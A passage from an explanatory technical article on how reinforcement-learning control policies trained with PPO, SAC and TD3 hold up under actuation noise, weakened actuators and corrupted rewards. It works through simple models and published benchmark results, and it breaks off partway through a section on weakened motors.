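# Robustness of reinforcement-learning policies to actuation noise, reduced action authority and corrupted reward signals

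## What are the three disturbances, and how do PPO, SAC and TD3 learn?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions tend to score higher. Roboticists use it to train controllers, usually in a simulator first, and then run them on real machines. A real machine seldom behaves exactly as the simulator did. Its motors may carry out commands inexactly (*actuation noise*), or they may have weakened, which reduces the controller's *action authority*, or how much effect its commands can have. The rewards may also have been wrong during training. Any difference between the reward the designers intended and the reward the program received is *reward corruption*.

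Research on robustness measures how much performance a controller loses under such disturbances, and much of it compares the learning algorithms proximal policy optimization (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). When a PPO controller loses less than an SAC one, the cause may be the algorithm, but it may also be the task, the details of the code or how performance is measured.

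### A simulated walker

Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a standard test task, is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. A two-legged figure with seven body parts moves in a vertical plane and must walk to the right. The *state* is the figure's full physical condition at any moment. Every 0.008 simulated seconds, the program receives an observation of 17 numbers (the torso's height, the angles of the torso and joints, and the velocities of all of these) and returns an *action* of six torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The *reward* for each step is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. An episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian. Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

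The *policy* is the learned rule, in practice a neural network, that maps each observation to an action. Its *return* is the total reward over an episode. *Clean return* is the return without a disturbance, and *retention* is the return under a disturbance divided by the clean return.

Retention can be misleading because of the point for staying upright. A walker that stands still for a whole episode collects about 1,000 points. If a fault reduces two policies with clean returns of 2,000 and 4,000 to standing still, the first retains 50% and the second 25%, although both robots now behave the same way.

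To improve a policy, an algorithm needs an estimate of which of the thousand actions helped. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the average of Q over the policy's own actions in that state, and the *advantage* is the difference, A = Q − V. If a walker that is tipping forward can expect another 300 points, and swinging the left thigh forward raises that to 310, the swing has an advantage of +10. These quantities are not directly observable, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates them. It does so by means of the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

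Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the policy's action there, E an average, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. Reward influences learning only through estimates like this. Through the equation, a false reward at one step also changes the estimated value of the steps that led up to it.

### PPO: small steps on fresh data

PPO trains a stochastic policy. For each of the walker's six torques, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the torque is drawn at random. As described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), PPO alternates between running the current policy for a fixed number of steps and updating it on the resulting data. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. PPO then discards the data and collects a new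 batch with the updated policy.

A large update on one batch can wreck a policy, and PPO's main idea is a limit on the step. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For each recorded step, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip forces ρ into the given range and ε is typically 0.2. Take an action with advantage 2. Raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 raises the objective from 2 to 2.4, and beyond 1.2 there is nothing more to gain. The limit is one-sided, though. If an update has by mistake made a bad action (A = −2) one and a half times as probable, the objective counts the full −3, so the pressure to undo the mistake remains. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks with three *seeds* each (a seed is the starting number for a run's randomness), on a scale where a random policy scores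 0 and the best result 1. PPO scored 0.82 with ε at 0.2. Without any limit it scored −0.39, because on one task the runs ended far worse than random.

When rewards are corrupted, PPO's clipping reduces how far one batch of wrong advantages can move the policy, but a reward that is wrong in the same direction in every batch will still move it a little each time.

The advantage estimate adds the prediction error at each step, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), to the errors that follow, with shrinking weights. Most code then normalizes the advantages, a step the original description leaves out. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), which reconstructs OpenAI's reference code, reports that the program subtracts the mean of the advantages in each small group of steps and divides by their standard deviation. With the reference settings for robot tasks, a batch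 has 2,048 steps and a group has 64. Once the critic has adjusted, multiplying every reward by ten therefore leaves the policy update nearly unchanged.

Normalising advantages amplifies the remaining estimation noise when the real differences between actions are small, as they are late in training, because it divides by a small spread. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports this effect. Without normalisation, the training reward was comparable and validation results on competition mathematics problems were better. On simulated robots, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) found that normalising advantages made little difference to performance. Neither result involves corrupted rewards, so the effect of normalisation when the reward itself is noisy is a separate question. The 2020 experiments also show the risk of generalising from one task. Normalising the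 critic's targets, a related technique, was crucial on two of the simulated bodies but significantly hurt performance on the walker.

PPO samples torques from a bell curve, which has no limits, but the walker only accepts torques between -1 and 1. The reference code clips the sampled action before sending it to the simulator but stores the unclipped one for learning. At the start of training, the curve is centred near 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so roughly a third of the sampled torques fall outside the valid range, and for these the stored torque differs from the one applied.

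The same ICLR Blog Track article lists the returns that different software libraries report for PPO on the walker, which range from about 2,500 to about 4,500. The libraries trained for different numbers of steps and on different simulator versions, so the range is not due to code alone. Still, "PPO" in a robustness comparison can refer to any of several different implementations.

### TD3: one action per state, and distrust of high estimates

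TD3's policy is deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same six torques. The learner therefore needs added noise to explore. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action during training, but not during evaluation. Every step goes into a *replay buffer*, which in their experiments holds the agent's entire history, and each update uses 100 steps drawn from it at random. TD3 gets far more use out of each step than PPO does, but a corrupted reward in the buffer can also be reused in many updates, whereas PPO would discard it with its batch.

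The policy learns by shifting its action in whatever direction the critic's Q rises. That creates a problem, because the critic makes errors, and a policy that climbs Q will climb the errors too. Actions that the critic overrates become the actions the policy chooses, and the Bellman equation then spreads the inflated values to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues answer with three changes, two of which are visible in the target towards which they train the critic:

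y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′ + η), Q₂(s′, a′ + η) )

TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. The small random term η, with standard deviation 0.2 and limits of ±0.5, adds noise to the target action. The critics therefore learn roughly the average value of nearby actions, which flattens narrow, probably spurious peaks in Q. This noise is used only to compute the target and never reaches the robot's motors. Whether it still makes the policy more tolerant of real motor noise is an empirical question. TD3 also updates the policy once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics' estimates time to settle. For the same reason, it computes the target values with slowly updated copies of the networks.

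When Fujimoto and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, the effect depended heavily on the task. Without the twin critics, the average return fell from 4,565 to 2,579 on the walker and from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a four-legged body, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, a running two-legged body. On the walker, removing the target noise lowered the return by about 500 points, while removing the delay did not lower it.

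### SAC: a bonus for staying random

SAC also uses a replay buffer and takes the lower of two critics' estimates, an idea it adopted from TD3. Its policy, however, is stochastic like PPO's, and the algorithm pays the policy for remaining so. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, maximise the expected sum of

r + αH

at every step, where H is the *entropy* of the policy in that state, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and α is the *temperature*, which sets how many points of reward a unit of entropy is worth. At α = 0 the ordinary objective returns. The critic's target gains a matching term:

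y = r + γ [ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

Here π(a′ | s′) is the probability density of the sampled action a′. Rare actions have a low density, so they raise the target.

The policy update moves the action probabilities towards being proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. If one action is worth 1 point more than another, the better action is about 2.7 times as probable at α = 1 and about 22,000 times as probable at α = 0.1. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. SAC with a fixed temperature is therefore sensitive to the scale of the reward, and Haarnoja and colleagues note that a badly chosen temperature can degrade performance drastically. To address this, they let the algorithm adjust α during training, raising it when the policy's average entropy falls below a target and lowering it when the entropy is above the target.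 This largely cancels out a change of reward scale, which PPO handles through normalisation instead.

Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated both SAC and PPO with the randomness switched off, using the mean action. Schulman and colleagues instead scored PPO on its last 100 training episodes, when the policy was still sampling its actions. The two procedures can produce different clean returns for the same network, and therefore different retention.

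The two 2018 papers also disagree about which algorithm is better. Fujimoto and colleagues report returns on the walker of 4,683 for TD3 and 1,284 for SAC, while Haarnoja and colleagues find that SAC roughly matches the other methods, including TD3, on easy tasks and does much better on hard ones. Fujimoto and colleagues used code from SAC's developers that predated the later paper's revisions. They also re-tuned DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 extends, and its return on the walker rose from 1,844 to 3,098 without any of TD3's new ideas. Because clean returns depend this much on version and tuning, a modest gap in robustness between two algorithms is weak evidence until it appears in more than one implementation.

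### Disturbed actions as formulas

Let a be the action a policy commands and ã the action the robot carries out. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that sorts disturbances into those on observations, actions and the environment. It writes the general form of an action disturbance as ã = D(a), where D can be any function, random or not. Most experiments use one of a few simple functions. The table shows their effect on a single walker joint at a gentle command and at full torque.

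| Disturbance | Action carried out | Command 0.3 | Command 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise, σ = 0.2 | clip(a + ξ, −1, 1), with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²) | 0.3 on average | 0.92 on average |
| Random replacement, p = 0.1 | a random action with probability p, otherwise a | 0.3 nine times in ten | 1.0 nine times in ten |
| Loss of effectiveness, k = 0.5 | k × a | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Saturation, c = 0.5 | clip(a, −c, c) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
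| Dead joint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked joint | none: the angle is fixed | no movement | no movement |

Clipping causes the 0.92 in the first row. At full torque, noise can only reduce the applied torque, by about 0.4σ on average. Noise therefore weakens a policy that habitually commands the extremes as well as making it less precise, whereas a policy that works in the middle of the range loses only precision.

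Loss of effectiveness and saturation leave the same maximum torque in this example, but saturation affects only commands above that maximum, while loss of effectiveness halves every command. A policy with torque in reserve could in principle compensate for the loss of effectiveness by doubling its commands.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study replacement where the substitute is the worst available action, which they compare to a sudden push. Their other model blends the agent's action a with an adversary's action b, ã = (1 − m)a + mb, and resembles a steady interfering force. Blending also shrinks the agent's own command by the factor 1 − m, so it includes a loss of effectiveness. Some deterministic policy is always optimal under replacement, but the best policy under blending may have to be random. Both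 disturbances are *adversarial perturbations*, meaning that they are bounded and chosen to lower the return as much as possible. A policy's score under them is a poor guide to its score under ordinary noise of the same size.

Real faults usually differ from joint to joint. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives each joint its own factor k. Setting k to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0 on one to three of a walker's six joints produces 1,544 distinct faults.

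Whether k = 0 resembles a power loss or a locked joint depends on what the action means. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) distinguishes power loss, where the motor produces no torque and the joint swings freely, from locking, where a broken gear or jammed transmission holds the joint still. A knee without power folds under the robot's weight, but a locked knee can still carry it. If actions are torques, as on the walker, k = 0 is a power loss. Many legged robots instead receive target angles, as offsets from a default pose, and an inner controller drives each joint towards its target. For these robots, Zhang and colleagues multiply the offset by k, so at k = 0 a working motor holds the joint at its default angle.

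Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) instead scale the motor's torque in *FT-WBC*, so k = 0 leaves the joint limp. They model a locked joint separately, by clipping its position command to within 0.05 radians of a fixed angle. Both groups use the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, but their results for a "fully disabled" joint are for quite different faults.

Actuation noise is different from exploration noise, which the algorithms generate themselves. The learner adds exploration noise to the command to try new actions, records the action it tried, and can switch the noise off when training ends. Actuation noise enters after the command, so the recorded action differs slightly from the one the motors carry out, and no setting of the learner removes it.

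### Disturbed rewards, and when they can matter

Reward corruption has the same form, r̃ = f(r), where r is the intended reward and r̃ is the reward the learner receives. The function may add random noise to the reward, multiply it by a constant, add a constant, or flip its sign, either always or with some probability. It may also depend on the state, as when a faulty sensor reads the walker's speed as too high only while the walker is falling.

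By this definition, some reward corruption is deliberate. The reference PPO code divides each reward by a running estimate of the spread of returns, then clips the result to between −10 and 10. For Atari games, it keeps only the sign of the reward. Clipping limits the effect of a single extreme reward, but that reward also inflates the running estimate used to scale later ones.

A *training-time* disturbance is present while the policy learns, and a *test-time* disturbance is present only when the finished policy runs. Both kinds apply to disturbed actions. A walker that trains with one knee at half strength learns to walk with that knee, because the weakness is part of the environment it trains in. If the knee instead loses half its strength after training, the walker has to use a policy fitted to a different body.

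Disturbed rewards are another matter. Consider a *frozen policy*, one that no longer learns and does not take reward as an input. The probability of any particular sequence of states and actions is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by two factors:

π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, ã)

The first factor is the policy's probability of choosing the action, and the second is the probability that physics then leads to the next state. Disturbing the action changes ã, and therefore what happens next. The reward appears in neither factor, so applying f to it changes the logged score but not the robot's steps or when it falls.

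That score can change greatly even when the policy's behaviour does not. If r̃ = cr + b, an episode of T steps with true return G has a logged return of cG + bT. Flipping the sign (c = −1, b = 0) turns a walker's return of 4,000 into −4,000, a retention of −100%. With b = 0, retention equals c for every policy from every algorithm, so it cannot be used to rank them. Noise that averages to zero does not change the expected score.

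At least one benchmark was designed without accounting for this. *ARCUS-H* tests policies trained with seven algorithms, including PPO, SAC and TD3, over 40 normal episodes, 40 disturbed ones and 40 more normal ones. Reward inversion is one of its four disturbances. On the Hugging Face forum, a commenter pointed out that the software library behind the benchmark computes actions from observations alone. The developer agreed that for frozen policies the inversion "only affects the logged reward signal" and said they would classify it separately. This undercuts the benchmark's announced main finding, a correlation of just 0.14 between a policy's normalised reward and its rate of "collapse" under inversion. Because the policies behaved no differently during the inverted episodes, that figure reflects how the benchmark computes its scores.

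The argument fails for a policy that is still learning. If a robot keeps updating its network during use, it trains on every reward it receives, so a corrupted one can change its later behaviour. The argument also fails for a policy that takes recent rewards as input, as some designs do so that the policy can adapt to a new task within an episode. A recurrent policy, which carries an internal summary from one step to the next, is unaffected as long as that summary comes only from observations and actions.

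## How far do policies fall when their actions are noisy?

The return usually falls when a frozen policy that trained without disturbance runs on a robot whose motors add random noise to every command. This happens even if the noise averages zero, so that each joint still receives the commanded torque on average. The size of the loss depends on how sharply the return drops when an action is slightly off, and on whether the noise moves the robot into states where further errors reduce the return more.

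### Why noise that averages zero still costs points

Let V, Q and A describe the policy as it performs without noise. Now follow a noisy episode and add up r + γV(s′) − V(s) over its steps, multiplying step t by γᵗ. Each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next step. What remains is the return of the noisy episode minus V at the starting state, which is the return the policy could expect without noise. But the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s) after an action is also the advantage of that action. Therefore

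noisy return − clean return = E[ Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, ãₜ) ]

where ãₜ is the action carried out at step t, and the average E runs over noisy episodes. This is the performance-difference identity, stated here for discounted returns.

Adding noise ξ to the action in a single state s lowers the score by an average of ℓ(s) = V(s) − E[Q(s, a + ξ)] points. The total loss is the sum of ℓ over the states that the noisy robot visits. Part of this loss would occur even if the robot kept to its usual states and only acted worse in them. The rest arises because the noisy robot ends up in other states, where ℓ may be larger. Q already includes the later effects of a single push, such as a stumble twenty steps afterwards, so ℓ includes them too. The unfamiliar states add the loss from further pushes that arrive before the robot has recovered.

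For small noise, ℓ has a simple form. With one joint, Q(s, a + ξ) is roughly Q + Q′ξ + ½Q″ξ², where Q′ is the slope of Q at the commanded action and Q″ its curvature. Averaging removes the slope term, because errors in the two directions cancel. Squared errors do not cancel, and their average is the variance σ². With independent noise of equal size on several joints, the curvatures add up:

ℓ(s) ≈ −½ σ² tr H

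Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of Q with respect to the action, and tr H, its trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. A well-trained policy picks actions near a peak of Q, where curvature is negative, so noise lowers the score. The loss is small if the peak is broad and flat. Doubling small noise should quadruple the loss. The formula has no term for the learning algorithm, which can affect ℓ only through the policy it produces. Q combines the physics, the reward and the policy's later actions.

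The formula assumes that the noise still averages zero after the torque limits have acted. This fails for a joint already at full torque, because clipping lowers the average torque in proportion to σ. If Q is still rising at the limit, as it often is, the slope term remains and the loss grows with σ instead of σ². That is much worse for small noise, since σ is ten times σ² at σ = 0.1. Under random replacement with probability p, the loss is p times the gap between V and the average Q of a random action. This loss depends on how bad random actions are, not on the curvature at the peak.

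When a policy samples its actions, as PPO and SAC policies do unless the experimenter turns sampling off, the sampling noise already lowers its clean return. If the policy samples with a standard deviation of 0.3, its variance is 0.09, and actuation noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the total variance only to 0.10. The measured loss will be small, partly because the clean return used as the baseline already includes most of the loss from noise.

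### A system with a single number

Suppose the whole state is one number x, which should stay at zero, and

next x = 1.2x + u + ξ

Without control (u = 0), any error grows by 20% per step. Suppose the policy is u = −gx, where g sets how strongly it corrects the error. Each step then shrinks x to c = 1.2 − g times its previous value and adds new noise. The variance of x settles at σ²/(1 − c²), where these two effects balance. This is 1.33σ² for g = 0.7 and 5.26σ² for g = 0.3.

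If the penalty at each step is x², noise of σ = 0.1 lowers the firm policy's return by about 13 points over 1,000 steps and the gentle policy's by about 53. Without noise, their returns are hard to tell apart. Starting from x = 1, they lose 1.33 and 5.26 points over the entire episode, and starting from zero they lose nothing. Two policies with similar noise-free returns can therefore differ fourfold in their sensitivity to noise.

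The curvature formula gives the same loss per step as above. For this system V(x) = −x²/(1 − c²), so the second derivative of Q with respect to u is −2/(1 − c²), which the formula multiplies by σ²/2. The curvature differs between the two policies even though the task is the same, because Q depends on how well the policy corrects an error later.

The example can understate the loss from noise because its curvature is the same at every x, so unfamiliar states add nothing to the loss. For a walking robot they can add a lot, because a fall ends the episode and forfeits all remaining reward. If noise leaves the reward per step unchanged but adds a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, the average episode lasts 632 steps instead of 1,000, and the return falls by more than a third.

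If a constant push d replaces the noise in this example, x settles at d/(1 − c), which is 2d for the firm policy and 10d for the gentle one. The penalty per step is then 4d² for the firm policy and 100d² for the gentle one. These are 3 and 19 times the penalties under random noise with standard deviation d, which are 1.33d² and 5.26d².

### Balancing a pole

Cart-pole, a standard control exercise, is a slightly richer version of this system. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright and the cart centred. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues used cart-pole to compare disturbances of different shapes in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022). They trained policies with PPO, SAC and two adversarial methods, RARL and RAP. RARL trains the policy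 against a second network that learns to apply destabilising forces, while RAP draws the opponent from a population of such networks. In the main comparison, the only disturbances injected during training were those from the opponents.

The policies were tested with disturbances to the action, the observation or the dynamics (by tapping the top of the pole). Each disturbance was white noise, a step that started early and never ended, an impulse lasting two time steps, a sawtooth wave or a triangle wave. Its size was increased until every policy failed, and each setting was scored over 25 episodes of at most 250 time steps.

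White noise on the action did little harm to any of the four policies, and RAP scored slightly higher than the others throughout. Step disturbances did far more damage, as the constant push in the one-number system would suggest, and scores fell steeply once a policy could no longer hold the pole up. PPO withstood the largest steps, with a nearly ideal score up to a constant push of 5 newtons. SAC did slightly better than PPO against small steps but failed at smaller steps than PPO did.

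Impulses on the action and the dynamics made performance collapse as much as steps did, although Glossop and colleagues had expected policies to handle impulses more easily because the push soon disappears. A pole that has tipped too far will fall even if the push has stopped. RAP performed best of the four under white noise but worst under action impulses. Under the two waves, PPO again kept most of its score and SAC lost the most.

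Overall, the policies withstood disturbances to their actions better than disturbances to observations or dynamics. In the supplementary results, PPO's root-mean-square error from the target state was 0.215 without disturbance, 0.197 with Gaussian action noise of scale 1 and 0.264 with scale 3. A random tap of at most 1 newton on the pole raised the error to 20.1. The apparent improvement at scale 1 is not meaningful, because the undisturbed error varied across three tables (0.179, 0.202 and 0.215).

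The gap between 0.2 and 20 is far too large for chance, but the ranking of the three sites has been shown only for this machine and the error sizes tested. It does not show that action errors are less harmful in general. A newton on the cart and a newton on the pole are different disturbances, because the pole is the part that falls over. Observation errors are in metres and radians, so they can't be put on a common scale with either force.

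The main score divides each episode's reward by the number of steps the episode lasted, so an early failure lowers the score less than it would lower an ordinary return. When Glossop and colleagues replayed the sawtooth episodes, they found that RAP and RARL failed more often than PPO and SAC, although SAC's score had fallen the most under action disturbances.

They also tested a simulated drone that had to fly in a circle, varying its mass and the action noise together. The policies tracked the circle better with more action noise, and the effect was clearest for a risk-averse variant of SAC flying drones lighter than the one it had trained on. The curvature argument allows for this, because a policy whose commands are wrong for the drone it is flying is no longer at a peak of Q, and away from a peak the curvature can be positive.

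### Random noise and chosen pushes on four robots

For walking and running robots, the most complete figures come from Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. They propose a training method of their own, but their tables include ordinary PPO and TD3 as baselines, each with at least ten seeds. All actions lie between −1 and 1, and a disturbance may change each of them by at most ε, which is 0.15 for the four-legged Ant and 0.2 for the other robots. Within that limit they compare four kinds of push:

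- **Random:** every value between −ε and ε is equally likely.
- **Full-size random:** the push is either −ε or ε, at random.
- **One-step adversary:** the push is the one that lowers the policy's ordinary Q the most. This Q assumes that no more pushes will follow.
- **Planning adversary:** the push minimises a different Q, trained on the assumption that the worst pushes will continue for the rest of the episode.

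The adversaries need a critic to identify the worst push, so Nie and colleagues trained separate critics for each policy they attacked. The table gives mean returns with standard errors, and retention in brackets. Hopper is a one-legged robot.

| Policy | Clean | Random | Full-size random | One-step adversary | Planning adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2964 ± 232 | 2429 ± 242 (82%) | 1876 ± 250 (63%) | 540 ± 205 (18%) | −114 ± 217 (−4%) |
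| PPO, Walker2D | 4324 ± 351 | 4283 ± 320 (99%) | 3992 ± 267 (92%) | 2511 ± 370 (58%) | 1319 ± 425 (31%) |
| PPO, Hopper | 3180 ± 214 | 2916 ± 329 (92%) | 2713 ± 223 (85%) | 1551 ± 388 (49%) | 1473 ± 170 (46%) |
| TD3, Ant | 5548 ± 815 | 5447 ± 215 (98%) | 4656 ± 344 (84%) | 3435 ± 418 (62%) | 719 ± 529 (13%) |
| TD3, Walker2D | 3953 ± 358 | 3925 ± 321 (99%) | 3581 ± 238 (91%) | 1938 ± 438 (49%) | 740 ± 281 (19%) |
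| TD3, Hopper | 3155 ± 437 | 2145 ± 561 (68%) | 2134 ± 537 (68%) | 1110 ± 176 (35%) | 621 ± 50 (20%) |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9745 ± 663 | 8985 ± 678 (92%) | 7661 ± 649 (79%) | 5984 ± 221 (61%) | 2941 ± 416 (30%) |

Random noise of up to a fifth of full torque reduces the return of most of these policies by less than 10%. The exceptions are PPO on Ant and TD3 on Hopper. Neither algorithm is more robust on both tasks, since TD3's return barely falls on Ant and PPO's falls only 8% on Hopper. Even the larger losses are uncertain. PPO loses 535 points on Ant, but its returns with and without noise each have a standard error of about 240. Both returns come from the same networks, so the loss may be less uncertain than those errors suggest, but the published table does not give errors for the differences.

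Full-size random pushes have three times the variance of pushes drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, whose variance is ε²/3. If only curvature mattered, full-size pushes would therefore cause three times the loss. TD3 on HalfCheetah loses 760 points under uniform pushes and 2,084 under full-size ones, a ratio of 2.7. Elsewhere the ratio ranges from about 1 for TD3 on Hopper to 13 for TD3 on Walker2D. The small-noise formula should work best on HalfCheetah, because it is the only one of the four robots whose episodes do not end early when it loses its footing. However, each HalfCheetah return has a standard error near 660, so the close match could be luck.

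### Why the worst case is so much worse than the average

Full-size random pushes and the adversaries' pushes obey the same size limit, but PPO on Walker2D keeps 92% of its return under the random pushes and 31% under the planning adversary. The planning adversary cannot push harder, so the extra damage comes from how it chooses the direction of each push.

One reason is that a slope in Q is harmless on average and harmful in the worst case. Random noise moves the action uphill as often as downhill. An adversary always moves it downhill, and loses the policy points in proportion to ε, where random noise costs it only in proportion to ε². Qi (2025), in *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty*, sets out the continuous-time equations for disturbances that push the state directly, and the contrast is plain there. Random noise enters through ½ tr(σσᵀD²V), where σ is now the matrix through which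 noise reaches the state and D²V holds the second derivatives of V. An adversary who pushes through the same channels, and pays a price for large pushes, enters through

(η/2) ‖σᵀ∇V‖²

where ∇V is the slope of V and η is larger the cheaper it is to push.

A perfectly trained policy would leave an adversary little slope in Q to exploit, except at the torque limits, but the adversary can also coordinate its pushes across joints and over time. Walker2D has six joints, so full-size pushes have 64 possible combinations of signs. Random noise with independent signs produces the most harmful combination about once in 64 steps, and ten times in a row with a probability of about one in 10¹⁸. In the one-number system, the worst bounded disturbance is a constant push, which did 3 or 19 times the damage of random noise with the same standard deviation. The factor is (1 + c)/(1 − c), so it is largest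 for policies that correct errors slowly.

Comparing the two adversaries isolates the effect of planning ahead. TD3 on Ant keeps 62% of its return when the adversary looks for the worst single push and 13% when it plans a sequence of pushes. For PPO on Hopper, planning makes little difference (49% without it and 46% with it), perhaps because a one-legged robot falls after a few bad pushes either way. Both adversaries find their pushes by approximate search with learned critics, so the true worst-case return may be lower.

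The relevant figure depends on the cause of the disturbance. Random pushes are the better model for worn gears and electrical noise, because these disturbances are not timed to hit a robot at its weakest moment. But a motor that always delivers slightly too much torque is closer to the constant push, and is harmful for the same reason, even though the error is not deliberate.

The size of the noise matters as much as its kind. Nie and colleagues also tested their TD3 policies for Walker2D at four noise limits. The table shows the share of the clean return, 3,953, that the policies retained at each limit.

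| ε | Random | Full-size random | One-step adversary | Planning adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 97% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 91% | 49% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 60% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 38% | 12% | 2% |

Under random noise the losses are 6, 28, 190 and 488 points. Between noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, the loss grows roughly fourfold, as the curvature formula predicts, although these two losses are too small to measure reliably here. From 0.2 to 0.4 it grows about seventeenfold. The most likely explanation is that the part of the loss due to unfamiliar states grows, because larger pushes more often leave the walker off balance when the next one arrives.

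On this robot, full-size pushes at ε = 0.4 reduce TD3's return by nearly two thirds. At ε = 0.2, random noise would appear harmless to both PPO and TD3, so an experiment at that level alone could not show which is more robust. Results from a single noise level are therefore weak evidence that a policy is robust, and weaker evidence that two policies are equally robust.

Training without noise can also lead a policy towards the places where noise is most dangerous. Nie and colleagues show this in a small maze where the reward comes from getting a ball to a goal. TD3 learned a path close to the wall, which is efficient when every command is exact, but a small error can send the ball into the wall.

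### Other tests, and what their scores measure

Gu and colleagues ran PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah with Gaussian action noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 0.15, using three seeds. Performance dropped quickly as the noise increased, especially when the policies had trained without it. This drop seems more severe than the one Nie and colleagues found on the same robot, where TD3 kept 92% of its performance under random noise of standard deviation 0.115. The size of the disagreement is hard to judge because Gu and colleagues published curves and not a table of returns.

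Their SAC configuration is also unusual. Its temperature is fixed, which leaves it sensitive to reward scale, and its replay buffer holds 4,096 steps, against a million for the TD3 of Nie and colleagues, so it discards most of the agent's experience. The result therefore reflects this configuration more than SAC in general.

In another of their experiments, PPO controlled Ant while its actions were disturbed once every 50 steps, at strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward fell as the strength increased, but with so few seeds, chance differences between runs seem a more likely cause than the disturbances. If the strengths are standard deviations, the strongest setting has an average variance of 0.0002 per step. The random noise that reduced PPO's reward on Ant by 18% in the other experiments had a variance of 0.0075, nearly forty times as much. If the loss is proportional to variance, as the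 curvature argument implies, the strongest disturbance should reduce reward by about half a percent, which is too little to see in a plot.

You, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger noise sweep in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC and several related methods on eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, with 20 seeds each, and tested every policy for 30 episodes at a range of Gaussian noise levels. The simulator clipped the noisy actions to between −1 and 1. Their own method, MTC, adds a bonus to SAC for predictable sequences of states and actions. Averaged over the eight tasks, MTC scored higher than all the other methods at every level of action noise.

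This average does not measure retention, because You et al. divided each score by that of the best method on the task. A method that scores higher without noise therefore starts ahead. Without noise, SAC averages about 90% on this scale and MTC almost exactly 100%, so a ten-point gap under noise would not be evidence that MTC is more robust. SAC's deficit without noise is largest on Hopper Stand, where it scores 683 ± 114 and MTC 933 ± 12 (90% confidence intervals).

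The Walker Stand task, where a two-legged figure only has to stay upright, avoids the problem. SAC scores 985 and MTC 983 without noise, but MTC does significantly better once the actions are noisy. As in the one-number system, two policies with the same clean performance differ in how well they absorb errors. This is also good evidence that the task alone doesn't determine the sensitivity, since both policies control the same figure for the same reward.

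In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained every policy on cart-pole until it reached the maximum score of 500 without disturbance, then replaced some of its actions with random ones. Because all the policies started from the same score, any later difference in score is also a difference in the share of the original score they kept. The paper's method, a version of SAC that learns from a fixed set of recorded data and prepares for the worst plausible change in the environment, had the best overall results under replacement. Its lead over RFQI, an earlier robust method for recorded data, was largest when fewer than half of the actions were random.

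The recorded data complicate the comparison with policies that learn by acting. The policy that produced the data took a random action half of the time, so even the ordinary SAC baseline had learned from many states that follow a wrong action. This should reduce the loss that replacing actions would normally cause. Cui and colleagues show the spread of their results as half a standard deviation over 50 test episodes, which measures how much episodes differ but not how much the curves would change with a second training run.

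## What happens when actuators weaken, saturate or fail?

A weakened motor that delivers a fraction k of each command a makes an error of (k − 1)a, which always opposes the command and grows with its size. These errors add up over time, whereas random errors partly cancel. The motor may also be too weak to produce the force a task needs, in which case no policy can do the task.

### A weak motor in the one-number system

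Take again the system with a single number x that should stay at zero, and let its motor keep only a share k of its strength:

next x = 1.2x + ku

The firm policy, u = −0.7x, now multiplies x by c = 1.2 − 0.7k at each step. The error shrinks only while c is below 1, which requires k > 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286. The table shows the total penalty, again x² per step, for an episode that starts at x = 1.

| Remaining strength k | Multiplier c | Total penalty |
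|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 3.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 50.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.025 | grows without limit |

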